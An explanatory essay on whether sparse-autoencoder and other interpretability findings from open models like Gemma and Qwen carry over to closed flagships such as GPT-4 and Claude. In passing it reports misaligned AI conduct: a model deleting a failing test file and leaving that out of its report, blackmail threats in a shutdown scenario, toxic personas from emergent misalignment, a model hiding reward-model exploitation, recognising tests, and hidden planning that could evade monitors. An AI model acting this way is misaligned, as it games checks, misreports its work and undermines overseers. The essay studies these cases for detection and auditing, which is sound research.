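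A circuit's absence from a small model is much weaker evidence about a larger model than its presence is. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a flagship has some planning circuit, that 80% of such circuits in flagships are missing from their siblings, and that a sibling never has one that its flagship lacks. Learning that the sibling lacks the circuit then lowers the researcher's estimate for the flagship from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. The estimate will also change little for any other ability that tends to develop as models get larger. A failed search of the sibling would lower it even less, because the search can miss a circuit that is there.

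This matters most for safety-related abilities. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor its text. They saw little complex planning in Qwen3, but the trend across model sizes is a better guide to a flagship than the lack of such planning at 14B. Researchers could use the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to look for the same trend in Gemma 3 models up to 27B. If backward planning in the couplet experiment grew steadily from 1B to 27B, that would be a reason to expect it in Gemini, even if the 27B model still planned less than Haiku.

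## How large are the dictionaries made for flagships, and what has been withheld?

A search can also fail in the closed model, even when the developer has full access and a far wider dictionary than any in an open suite. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each described very large SAEs for a closed model. Both explained their methods and let outsiders browse latents on a website, but neither released the SAEs.

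### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. It reads the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features without the layer being specialised for predicting the next token. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), includes a latent for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Other latents fire on technical concepts such as algebraic rings, or on the same concept in several languages. But many latents, particularly in GPT-4, also fire on text that does not fit any single meaning. Gao and colleagues used stretches of only 64 tokens for training, which they say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

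*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model and so not strictly a flagship. The SAEs take the residual stream halfway through the model as input, use fewer than 300 latents per token on average, and explain at least 65% of the variance. Some latents activate on images, although the SAEs' training data contained none. One latent for security flaws in code also activates on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and setting it to five times its highest observed value made Sonnet write a program with a memory error.

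| Closed model | Latents | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Anthropic's largest SAE has twice as many latents as OpenAI's but fewer live ones. Both teams count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire on any of 10 million tokens, so some "dead" latents may represent something real but very rare.

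Later publications give more detail about what the dictionaries are used for than about their size. An exception is the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million latents. Anthropic used SAE latents and attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6, according to its system card, the safety report released with the model. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also relies on SAE latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on that card, places the SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and quotes the index numbers of four latents: 96,697, 275,079, 432,839 and 1,655,515.

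If all four latents come from one dictionary, it has at least 1.66 million latents, and probably not many times more. Assuming the numbering is arbitrary, there is about a 6 in a million chance that four latents from a dictionary of 34 million would all have numbers this low. A width of around 2 million would fit well. This inference is based on only four numbers, and Anthropic may have wider SAEs that the notes don't mention. But it suggests that dictionaries for closed models have not simply grown along with the models.

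### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves as SAEs for GPT-4 get larger. They scaled every activation to the same length, which keeps a few enormous activations from dominating the result. Their errors are therefore not directly comparable with most of the FVU figures for the open suites. For the best use of a given amount of compute, they found

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

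Here L is the FVU and C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The error has a fixed part of 0.09 and a part that shrinks slowly as compute increases. Ten times as much compute lowers the shrinking part by 18%, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much. If the formula held far beyond the range OpenAI tested, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fixed part could come from noise or from other kinds of structure in the activations.

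They consider this formula somewhat unprincipled, because people train SAEs for their latents, and a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily. They therefore also trained SAEs until they stopped improving, and fitted the error to the number of latents n and the number k active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term is the floor for a given k. The table applies the formula to several widths.

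| Latents | FVU with 32 active | FVU with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 262K | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The row for 16 million is an extrapolation, because OpenAI lacked the compute to train its largest SAE until it stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an SAE that far grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Going from 262K to 16 million latents, a factor of about 64, would take about 15 times as many tokens. Since the compute per token also grows with the number of latents, total compute would be nearly a thousand times higher.

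Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents, the larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and widening the dictionary helped them less. A 262K dictionary would therefore probably describe a flagship less completely than one of the same size describes a small sibling.

Delta loss is hard to interpret on its own. A common score based on it assigns 0% to replacing the activations with zeros and 100% to the original model. The 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well. Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much pretraining compute would produce a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when a single layer's activations are passed through the SAE. They found it would take 10% of GPT-4's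 pretraining compute. The SAE doesn't necessarily lack 90% of GPT-4's features, since a few missing features that later layers rely on could cause much of the drop in performance.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million-latent SAE, however, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

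To search for a concept, they ran a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", through the model and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what activates each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. This method would miss a latent that ranked below fifth or had a poor description, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher than 60%.

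To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers applied the same search to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Elements that the training text often mentions almost always had a latent, while those it seldom mentions did not. In all four groups, wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

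1 / (number of live latents)

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues think their SAEs may have orders of magnitude too few latents to cover everything in Sonnet. They say that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. OpenAI estimates that a full map of a frontier model may need billions or trillions of features.

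A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two latents, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State, that could together specify New York City. A search for a New York City latent would fail even though the information was in the reconstruction.

### Compared with the open suites

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 is about 64 times as wide as the 262K dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, but it covers only one layer, while those dictionaries cover all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Together, the 262K residual-stream SAEs for those layers have about 16 million latents, although many of these must repeat from layer to layer.

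Each of these SAEs has the 2.8 billion parameters mentioned earlier. They consist of the encoder's and decoder's weights, a bias and a threshold for each latent, and one decoder bias for each of the 5,376 entries of an activation:

2 × 262,144 × 5,376 + 2 × 262,144 + 5,376 ≈ 2.82 billion parameters

This is about a tenth the size of Gemma 3 27B. At the same activation length, a dictionary with 16 million latents would have more than 170 billion parameters, and one with a billion latents would have nearly 11 trillion. Gao and colleagues had to split their largest SAE into 512 parts to train it. The activation lengths of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can calculate the exact sizes of their SAEs.

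The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rough idea of what each width can cover. The next table assumes that the rule holds for other models and training methods, which nobody has shown, and that all latents in the open suites are live.

| Dictionary | Live latents | Rarest concepts with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, narrow | 16K | 1 in 16,000 tokens |
| Qwen-Scope, widest | 128K | 1 in 130,000 |
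| Gemma Scope 2, every layer | 262K | 1 in 260,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, widest | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, widest | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 15 million | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose a concept appears once in 3 million tokens, and a closed model and an open model represent it equally well. A dictionary like the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet would probably have a latent for it, but probably none of the open dictionaries in the table would. Someone who compared the lists of latents might wrongly conclude that the open model lacks the concept.

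### Why a latent may be missing

A dictionary may lack a latent for a property because the model doesn't represent that property, because the dictionary is too narrow, or because the SAE's training text contained too few examples. An open suite and a flagship's dictionary usually differ in model, width, and training text.

The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same layer of the same model. One San Francisco latent in the narrowest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The two wider SAEs also have a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest. These differences can't come from the model, since it was the same each time. The London boroughs are a similar case, because Sonnet's answers show that it has the information.

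Width is harder to separate from data. Templeton and colleagues trained the Sonnet SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. They therefore can't tell how far a missing latent reflects what Sonnet learned and how far it reflects the SAE's training text. Training SAEs of equal width on the same model, with text that mentions a few chosen elements or cities more often, would help settle this. The amount of text is unlikely to be the main limit for the open suites. A concept that appears once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times in the 8 billion tokens used to train many SAEs in the first Gemma Scope.

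Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, a recent closed model, describes a training episode in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. An SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model itself never wrote about grading.

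Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. It is inclined to believe the verbalizer, because the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the SAEs are too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible, but *White-Box Interpretability* notes that the verbalizer can make up details, and Anthropic did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the model's behaviour. Training a wider SAE on the same activations would test whether the SAEs were too small.

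Larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so comparing a sibling and a flagship at equal widths wouldn't be entirely fair. A developer could train dictionaries of several widths on both models, using the same text, and compare how coverage grows. If a latent appeared in the flagship's dictionary at 1 million latents but not in the sibling's, even at 16 million, the difference would more likely come from the models than from dictionary width.

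### What the companies withheld, and why

OpenAI published its code, its scaling formulas and a viewer for GPT-4's latents, which is meant to give a sense of what the latents may correspond to. It did not publish the weights of the GPT-4 SAE or the activations it was trained on, and gave no reason in its announcement. The formula for L(C) expresses compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so readers can't get an absolute amount from it alone.

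Anthropic published its method, scaling curves and an interactive map of related latents. Templeton and colleagues show texts that strongly activate individual latents and link to larger random samples. They did not publish the SAEs' weights or Sonnet's activations.

Anthropic says Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so the paper omits the model's size, leaves the units off some plots and uses a simplified tokenizer. The paper also doesn't link to the example texts for one latent, which fires on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence, because the researchers found them too unpleasant.

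The paper doesn't say specifically why the SAE weights are missing, but we can infer two possible reasons from the same concerns. Each decoder direction has one entry per dimension of the residual stream, so publishing even one direction would reveal the stream's width, an important clue to the model's size. The directions could also help anyone who stole the model's weights find and remove the features behind its refusals.

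Outsiders therefore have to take some findings on trust. For example, Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled latents from the narrowest SAE and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in earlier layers. Repeating the test would require both the SAE and Sonnet's activations.

New methods are easier to share when they are demonstrated on an open model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), participants in its fellowship programme present SAEs that read the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. For a turn of 500 tokens with 50 active latents each, an ordinary SAE gives 25,000 activations to look through, whereas a turn-averaged SAE gives about 50. They demonstrated the method on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, so others can repeat the experiment, which they can't do on Claude.

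### What a release would allow

Publishing the weights of a flagship's SAE would not let outsiders run it or steer the model with it, because both require access to the model's activations. The weights could still help them compare the flagship with its open sibling.

Researchers could compare the angles between directions, which don't depend on the coordinates. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. After a 90-degree rotation they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product is still 0.6. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Researchers could check whether the matching latents in Gemma are arranged the same way. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because Lan and colleagues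 found only weak agreement on a similar measure between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and because feature splitting changes which latents are neighbours.

With labelled examples, researchers could run the same texts through Gemma and look for latents that fire on the same words. Lists of only the strongest examples would make the labels look more accurate than they are. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" fits all of those cases, but it also fits many where the unit doesn't fire. A useful release would therefore include weak activations and similar texts on which the latent doesn't fire.

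If researchers could match enough latents by their labels and examples, they might be able to use the pairs of directions to estimate a linear map from the flagship to the sibling without access to the flagship's activations. For Gemma 3 27B, they would need at least 5,376 good pairs, and probably many more because the directions are noisy. They could then use the map to convert a flagship direction into a Gemma direction and test whether it produces the expected behaviour in Gemma. Success would show that Gemma uses a similar direction, but only the developer could confirm the effect in the flagship.

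A developer could publish only the activations of its latents on a public body of text, without releasing any weights or directions. Outsiders could then match those latents with Gemma's using the correlation method described earlier. With 300 active latents per token, and six bytes for each latent's index and value, 10 million tokens would take up about 18 gigabytes. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about ten times in that sample, so the developer would need to add texts chosen for the rare properties that matter most, such as deception or awareness of being graded.

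## Which findings have been checked in both open models and flagships?

A developer can test a claim on its closed model without publishing anything about the model's weights. In a handful of cases, researchers have studied much the same thing inside a closed model and open ones, although the experiments don't always match. These cases concern harmful personas, two new tools for reading activations, signs that a model recognises a test, and the choice between probes and dictionaries.

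### Harmful personas

Finetuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, a side effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, traces this effect in the closed model GPT-4o to a few latents for misaligned characters. The most influential one represents a "toxic persona". Adding its direction makes the model more misaligned, and subtracting it makes the model less so. The latent also distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones, in some cases before the researchers could see misalignment in sampled answers.

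Besides insecure code, incorrect training data in many other fields produced the effect. It also appeared in reasoning models during reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. Finetuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse it, even if that data was unrelated to alignment.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment on four open-weight models, using SAEs to compare each model before and after harmful finetuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

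This is the closest match among the cases. Both teams used latents, found personas, and could steer the behaviour in either direction. But the University of Bonn group had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it could match latents only by their descriptions. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the toxic-persona latent fires on the same text as its apparent counterparts in the open models.

Vetter and colleagues also give a reason to expect similar latents in many models. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with the latents that caused misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. GPT-4o's training data presumably included plenty of such stories, so models from different developers could have learned similar personas from similar text.

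*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the persona directions before any harmful finetuning and comparing them with an equal number of random directions. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately finetuned models converged on nearly the same direction. Comparing directions across models requires shared coordinates, so these models were presumably finetuned from copies of one starting model. This result doesn't show that different model families use the same direction.

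Emergent misalignment may also be an unusually easy case. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, suspects that it is fairly easy to detect because a very prominent linear direction represents it (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A good match here is therefore weak evidence that rarer or subtler features would match too.

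### Natural language autoencoders

The activation verbalizer from the previous section, which describes Claude's activations in words, is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. An NLA compresses an activation like an SAE does, but into a short text instead of a list of latents. The verbalizer (AV) reads an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the text and has to recover the activation:

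z = AV(h), ĥ = AR(z), trained to lower the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first finetuned them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then lowered the FVU from 0.6–0.7 to 0.2–0.4. The researchers scaled all activations to the same length, so these figures aren't comparable with most FVU figures for SAEs.

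The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, and the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against this. But the explanations sometimes include invented details. One explanation of a text about Korean history referred to a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

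Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Claude has no open sibling model, so outsiders can't run these NLAs, but Anthropic released the training code and NLAs for other developers' models. The website Neuronpedia offers two of the released NLAs, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Reinforcement learning for the Gemma NLA took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.62 to 0.29, which is within the range of the Claude NLAs.

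Measured by reconstruction, the method itself therefore works about as well on at least one open model as on Claude. The training data differed somewhat. Chat data made up half of the reinforcement learning mix for the open models, while about 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data.

There are fewer matching experiments for particular findings. The earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model plans the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. A rabbit also appears in the NLA's explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. To test this, the researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering worked only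 about half the time. So a finding from Anthropic's lightweight model also held, with a different method, in one of the company's flagships.

In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried an outside researcher's NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The NLA handled simple concepts surprisingly well, but they couldn't reproduce the poetry result with it. That failure is to be expected, since even the much larger Qwen3 models showed only weak rhyme planning.

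Whether a finding seems to carry over can depend on the layer examined. Replacing the activation, instead of adding a difference to it, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5 when the NLA read the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

An auditing experiment also showed that the choice of layer matters. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Explanations from an NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive. Those from NLAs two thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks, but not the motive behind them.

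An open model also influenced the method. Gemma 3 27B has rare activations of enormous length, which caused very large errors in early experiments, so the researchers applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. They kept the logarithm after they began scaling every activation to the same length, although it was no longer needed. Informal tests suggest that the explanations read better without it.

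### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also describes activations in words, but it is much cheaper. It improves on the logit lens, which reads off the words a middle layer would predict. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measure how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at that token and at every later one. They average these effects over a thousand texts:

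J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over tokens t, later or equal tokens t′, and texts

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The matrix W_U turns a final activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary, so each word gets its own direction at each layer.

Suppose a small push along direction a raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of four texts. A push along direction b raises it by 1.2 in one text and has no effect in the other three. On that one text b would score higher, but the averages are 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b. Averaging picks out directions that make the model more likely to mention spiders in general.

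The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these word directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in a layer, but the model seems to depend on it for reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the J-space, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions everywhere, Sonnet still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

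Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged over 25 texts instead of a thousand.

| Experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Works | Works |
| Recognising misspelled words | Works | Works |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Works | Moderate success |
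| Grouping layers into bands by similarity | Clear bands | Similar bands, less clean |
| Swapping an item the model has silently chosen | Reported item changes | Weak effect |
| Naming an associated concept | Works | Low scores, but related words rank high |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the middle step works better than swapping the answer | Swapping the answer works better |
| Planning a rhyme | Works | Failed |
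| Multi-step arithmetic | Works | Failed |

On a strict reading, two of the nine results carried over. The count rises to six if it includes every partial success and the association test, which Nanda considers a success because his data allowed only one correct answer. He suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the two failures.

The two-step recall result is also hard to interpret. If the directions for France and Paris are similar, inserting "France" also inserts some "Paris", so changing the middle step might change the answer even if the model never uses that step. In that case, swapping the answer directly should work at least as well, as it did in Qwen. In the relevant layers of Sonnet, swapping the answer worked less well than changing the middle step, which is better evidence that the model uses that step. Nanda thinks the facts he used were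 too easy to be a good test.

Other open-model results are also mixed. By July 2026, Lin and Chanin had J-lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B, and found that swaps in smaller models were easy to overdo. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a far older and smaller model. In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a reader describes testing whether the J-lens could detect when a version of Qwen2.5 7B was silently following a hint, using criteria fixed in advance. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only weighed word frequencies scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set. One comment isn't strong evidence, but few of the other tests fixed their criteria in advance.

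Nanda's team also reported a finding that began in the open model, Qwen. Its vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the J-space on ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Pushing against these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise wordplay. The team calls the result preliminary and suspects that models trained mainly on English have the same feature, but the J-lens may miss it there because no single English token expresses the phrase. A developer that ran the same procedure on a flagship could therefore get a negative result solely because of the model's vocabulary.

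### Representations of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is planning to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive, but the J-lens shows the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model is reading the early part of the prompt. Anthropic says that Sonnet sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers removed the directions for these and similar words.

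Nanda is cautious about this experiment because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and not mentioning a fake scenario may itself change how the reply continues. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model had not blackmailed anyone even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same kind of recognition in Opus 4.6 with an NLA. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each reply and flagged the reply if any explanation said the model was being tested. They flagged 16% of replies in a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. In the destructive-coding test, the model never voiced any suspicion of being tested.

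Flagging a reply for any one of 50 tokens could produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 200, about 22% of replies would be flagged by chance:

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 0.22

False alarms were much rarer than that in real conversations, at least on ordinary text. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

The measure also responded to changes as expected. Steering towards a direction for "this is a test" raised it in all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic either lowered it or had no effect. The measure isn't a calibrated estimate, though. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer replies than the number that openly mentioned a test, because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply.

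All of these NLA experiments used Opus 4.6, and the Qwen replication of the J-lens leaves out the blackmail experiment. These tools therefore provide much better evidence for this representation in closed models than in open ones. Researchers could make a closer comparison with the public NLA for Gemma 3 27B by giving Gemma the original and realistic versions of the same prompts, sampling the same number of tokens and applying the same grader. If Gemma showed no sign of recognising the tests, its age as well as its size could explain the result, since newer models may have been trained on more text about how companies test AI.

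### Probes for Gemini

A finding about method can apply to a flagship even if none of the open model's features do. In the harmful-intent study on Gemma 2, Google DeepMind found that a linear probe on the activations generalised better than a probe on SAE latents. If this is also true of Gemini, its monitors should use linear probes on activations.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini can show whether SAE probes do worse on that model only if the researchers also trained an SAE on the same activations and gave both methods the same labelled examples. Without that comparison, a probe that works well on Gemini would show only that harmful requests are easy to detect from its activations. The company may also have chosen probes partly because of the Gemma result, and if so, using that choice to confirm the result would be circular.

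The auditing experiment on Haiku 3.5 offers some indirect support. Anthropic reports that an auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, while an auditor with other interpretability tools, including an SAE, succeeded less than 3% of the time. An SAE also did worse than another method on Gemma, but the task, the competing method and the developer were all different.

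Nanda has tried the J-lens on Qwen and wants to replicate it on Gemini for use in audits. He predicts that it will be moderately useful. Because he made this prediction before doing the work, publishing the outcome would be informative whether or not he is right.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where the finding came first | Match between the closed and open experiments | Public suite in the original finding |
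|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personas | GPT-4o | Close | No |
| NLAs | Claude | Close for training, loose for findings | No |
| J-lens and J-space | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Close, with mixed results | No |
| Being tested | Claude | Tools available, experiment not repeated with them | No |
| Probes over SAEs | Gemma 2 | Depends on a comparison within Gemini | Yes, Gemma Scope |

None of these cases shows a researcher finding a feature with Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope and a developer then confirming it in a flagship. Only the lesson about probes began with a public suite, and it concerns a method rather than a feature. OpenAI and Anthropic found the rest with their own tools. Vetter and colleagues used SAEs for the open-model half of the persona case, but their abstract doesn't name a suite.

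Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers chose them because they were interesting. A laboratory is more likely to publish a striking result than to report that an unremarkable latent had no counterpart in another model. Other researchers then try to repeat the famous results, already knowing what to look for.

Most of these cases also start from the closed model, so they test how often a flagship's findings hold in its open sibling, but someone who uses an open suite wants to know how often the open model's findings hold in the flagship. The two rates can differ, so evidence on one can't simply stand in for the other. If a flagship has 100 features of some kind, its sibling has 50, and they share 40, then 40% of the flagship's features would turn up in the sibling, but 80% of the sibling's would turn up in the flagship.

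### A fair test

In a direct test, researchers would write down each claim from their work with an open suite before anyone looked at the flagship. The developer would then run the same procedure on its closed model and publish every result, including the failures.

Each claim would have to specify what counts as success. The finding about unknown names in Gemma 2 could become: "At one of three named depths, the percentage of names on which some latent fires is at least 40 points higher for unknown names than for known ones, in all four categories. Adding its direction raises refusals by at least 30 points more than adding a random direction of the same length." The developer would also need the names to test, the dictionary's width and sparsity, and how strongly to add the direction. Setting these choices in advance would have prevented the disagreement over whether two or six of the nine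 results on Qwen were successes. Naming several depths would reduce the risk of missing a feature, as some of the NLAs missed the hidden motive.

Researchers should first check a claim on the open model itself. If a latent doesn't reappear when they retrain the dictionary from a different seed, its absence from the flagship would mean little. The test should also allow for an inconclusive result. A claim about refusals can't be tested if the flagship never refuses the questions, and a failed search is inconclusive if the flagship's dictionary reconstructs the relevant activations badly.

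Suppose, as an illustration, that 14 of 20 claims hold. The observed success rate is 70%, but with so few claims the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for an observed proportion p out of n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 14 of 20 claims held (p = 0.7, n = 20), the interval would run from about 48% to 85%. That would rule out the idea that findings almost never transfer, but it wouldn't show whether the method fails half the time or usually works. If 56 of 80 claims held, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to between 59% and 79%. The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Twenty claims about refusal in one layer might all succeed or fail for the same reason, and the interval would then be too narrow.

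Selective publication could easily change the apparent success rate. If the developer reported the 14 successes but only two of the six failures, the rate would appear to be 14 out of 16, or 88%. If two of the six failures were really inconclusive, the rate among the remaining claims would be 14 out of 18, or 78%. Readers can calculate both rates if the developer publishes the full list.

The test also needs a comparison with an open model from an unrelated developer. If 13 of the same 20 claims held in that model, the 14 successes in the flagship would be weak evidence of a link between siblings, because the claims might hold for almost any language model. If only five held, being a sibling would matter much more. It would also help to report claims about features, interventions, circuits and methods separately, since a high success rate for simple features could hide a low one for circuits.

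Such a test would require the developer to disclose little about the flagship. For each claim, the developer would publish the outcome, the effect size and the effect size for a random direction. It wouldn't need to release any directions, activations or examples from users. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to run the procedure as agreed, unless an independent evaluator could observe the work.

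### Using the largest open model as a stand-in

Outsiders can run this kind of check without a developer's cooperation by treating the largest model in an open family as the flagship and testing on it only after they have fixed their claims. McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, so researchers could develop claims on the 4B model and test them on the 27B one, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. Doing the same with claims from the 270M, 1B and 12B models would show how the share that holds in the 27B model changes with the size gap. If that share falls steeply as the gap widens, that would be a reason to expect worse results in a still larger flagship.

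Everyone can already study Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers would need to hold it out deliberately. One group could develop the claims on the smaller models while another tests them on the 27B model. A group that had already looked at the 27B model's latents might unintentionally propose only claims it expected to hold.

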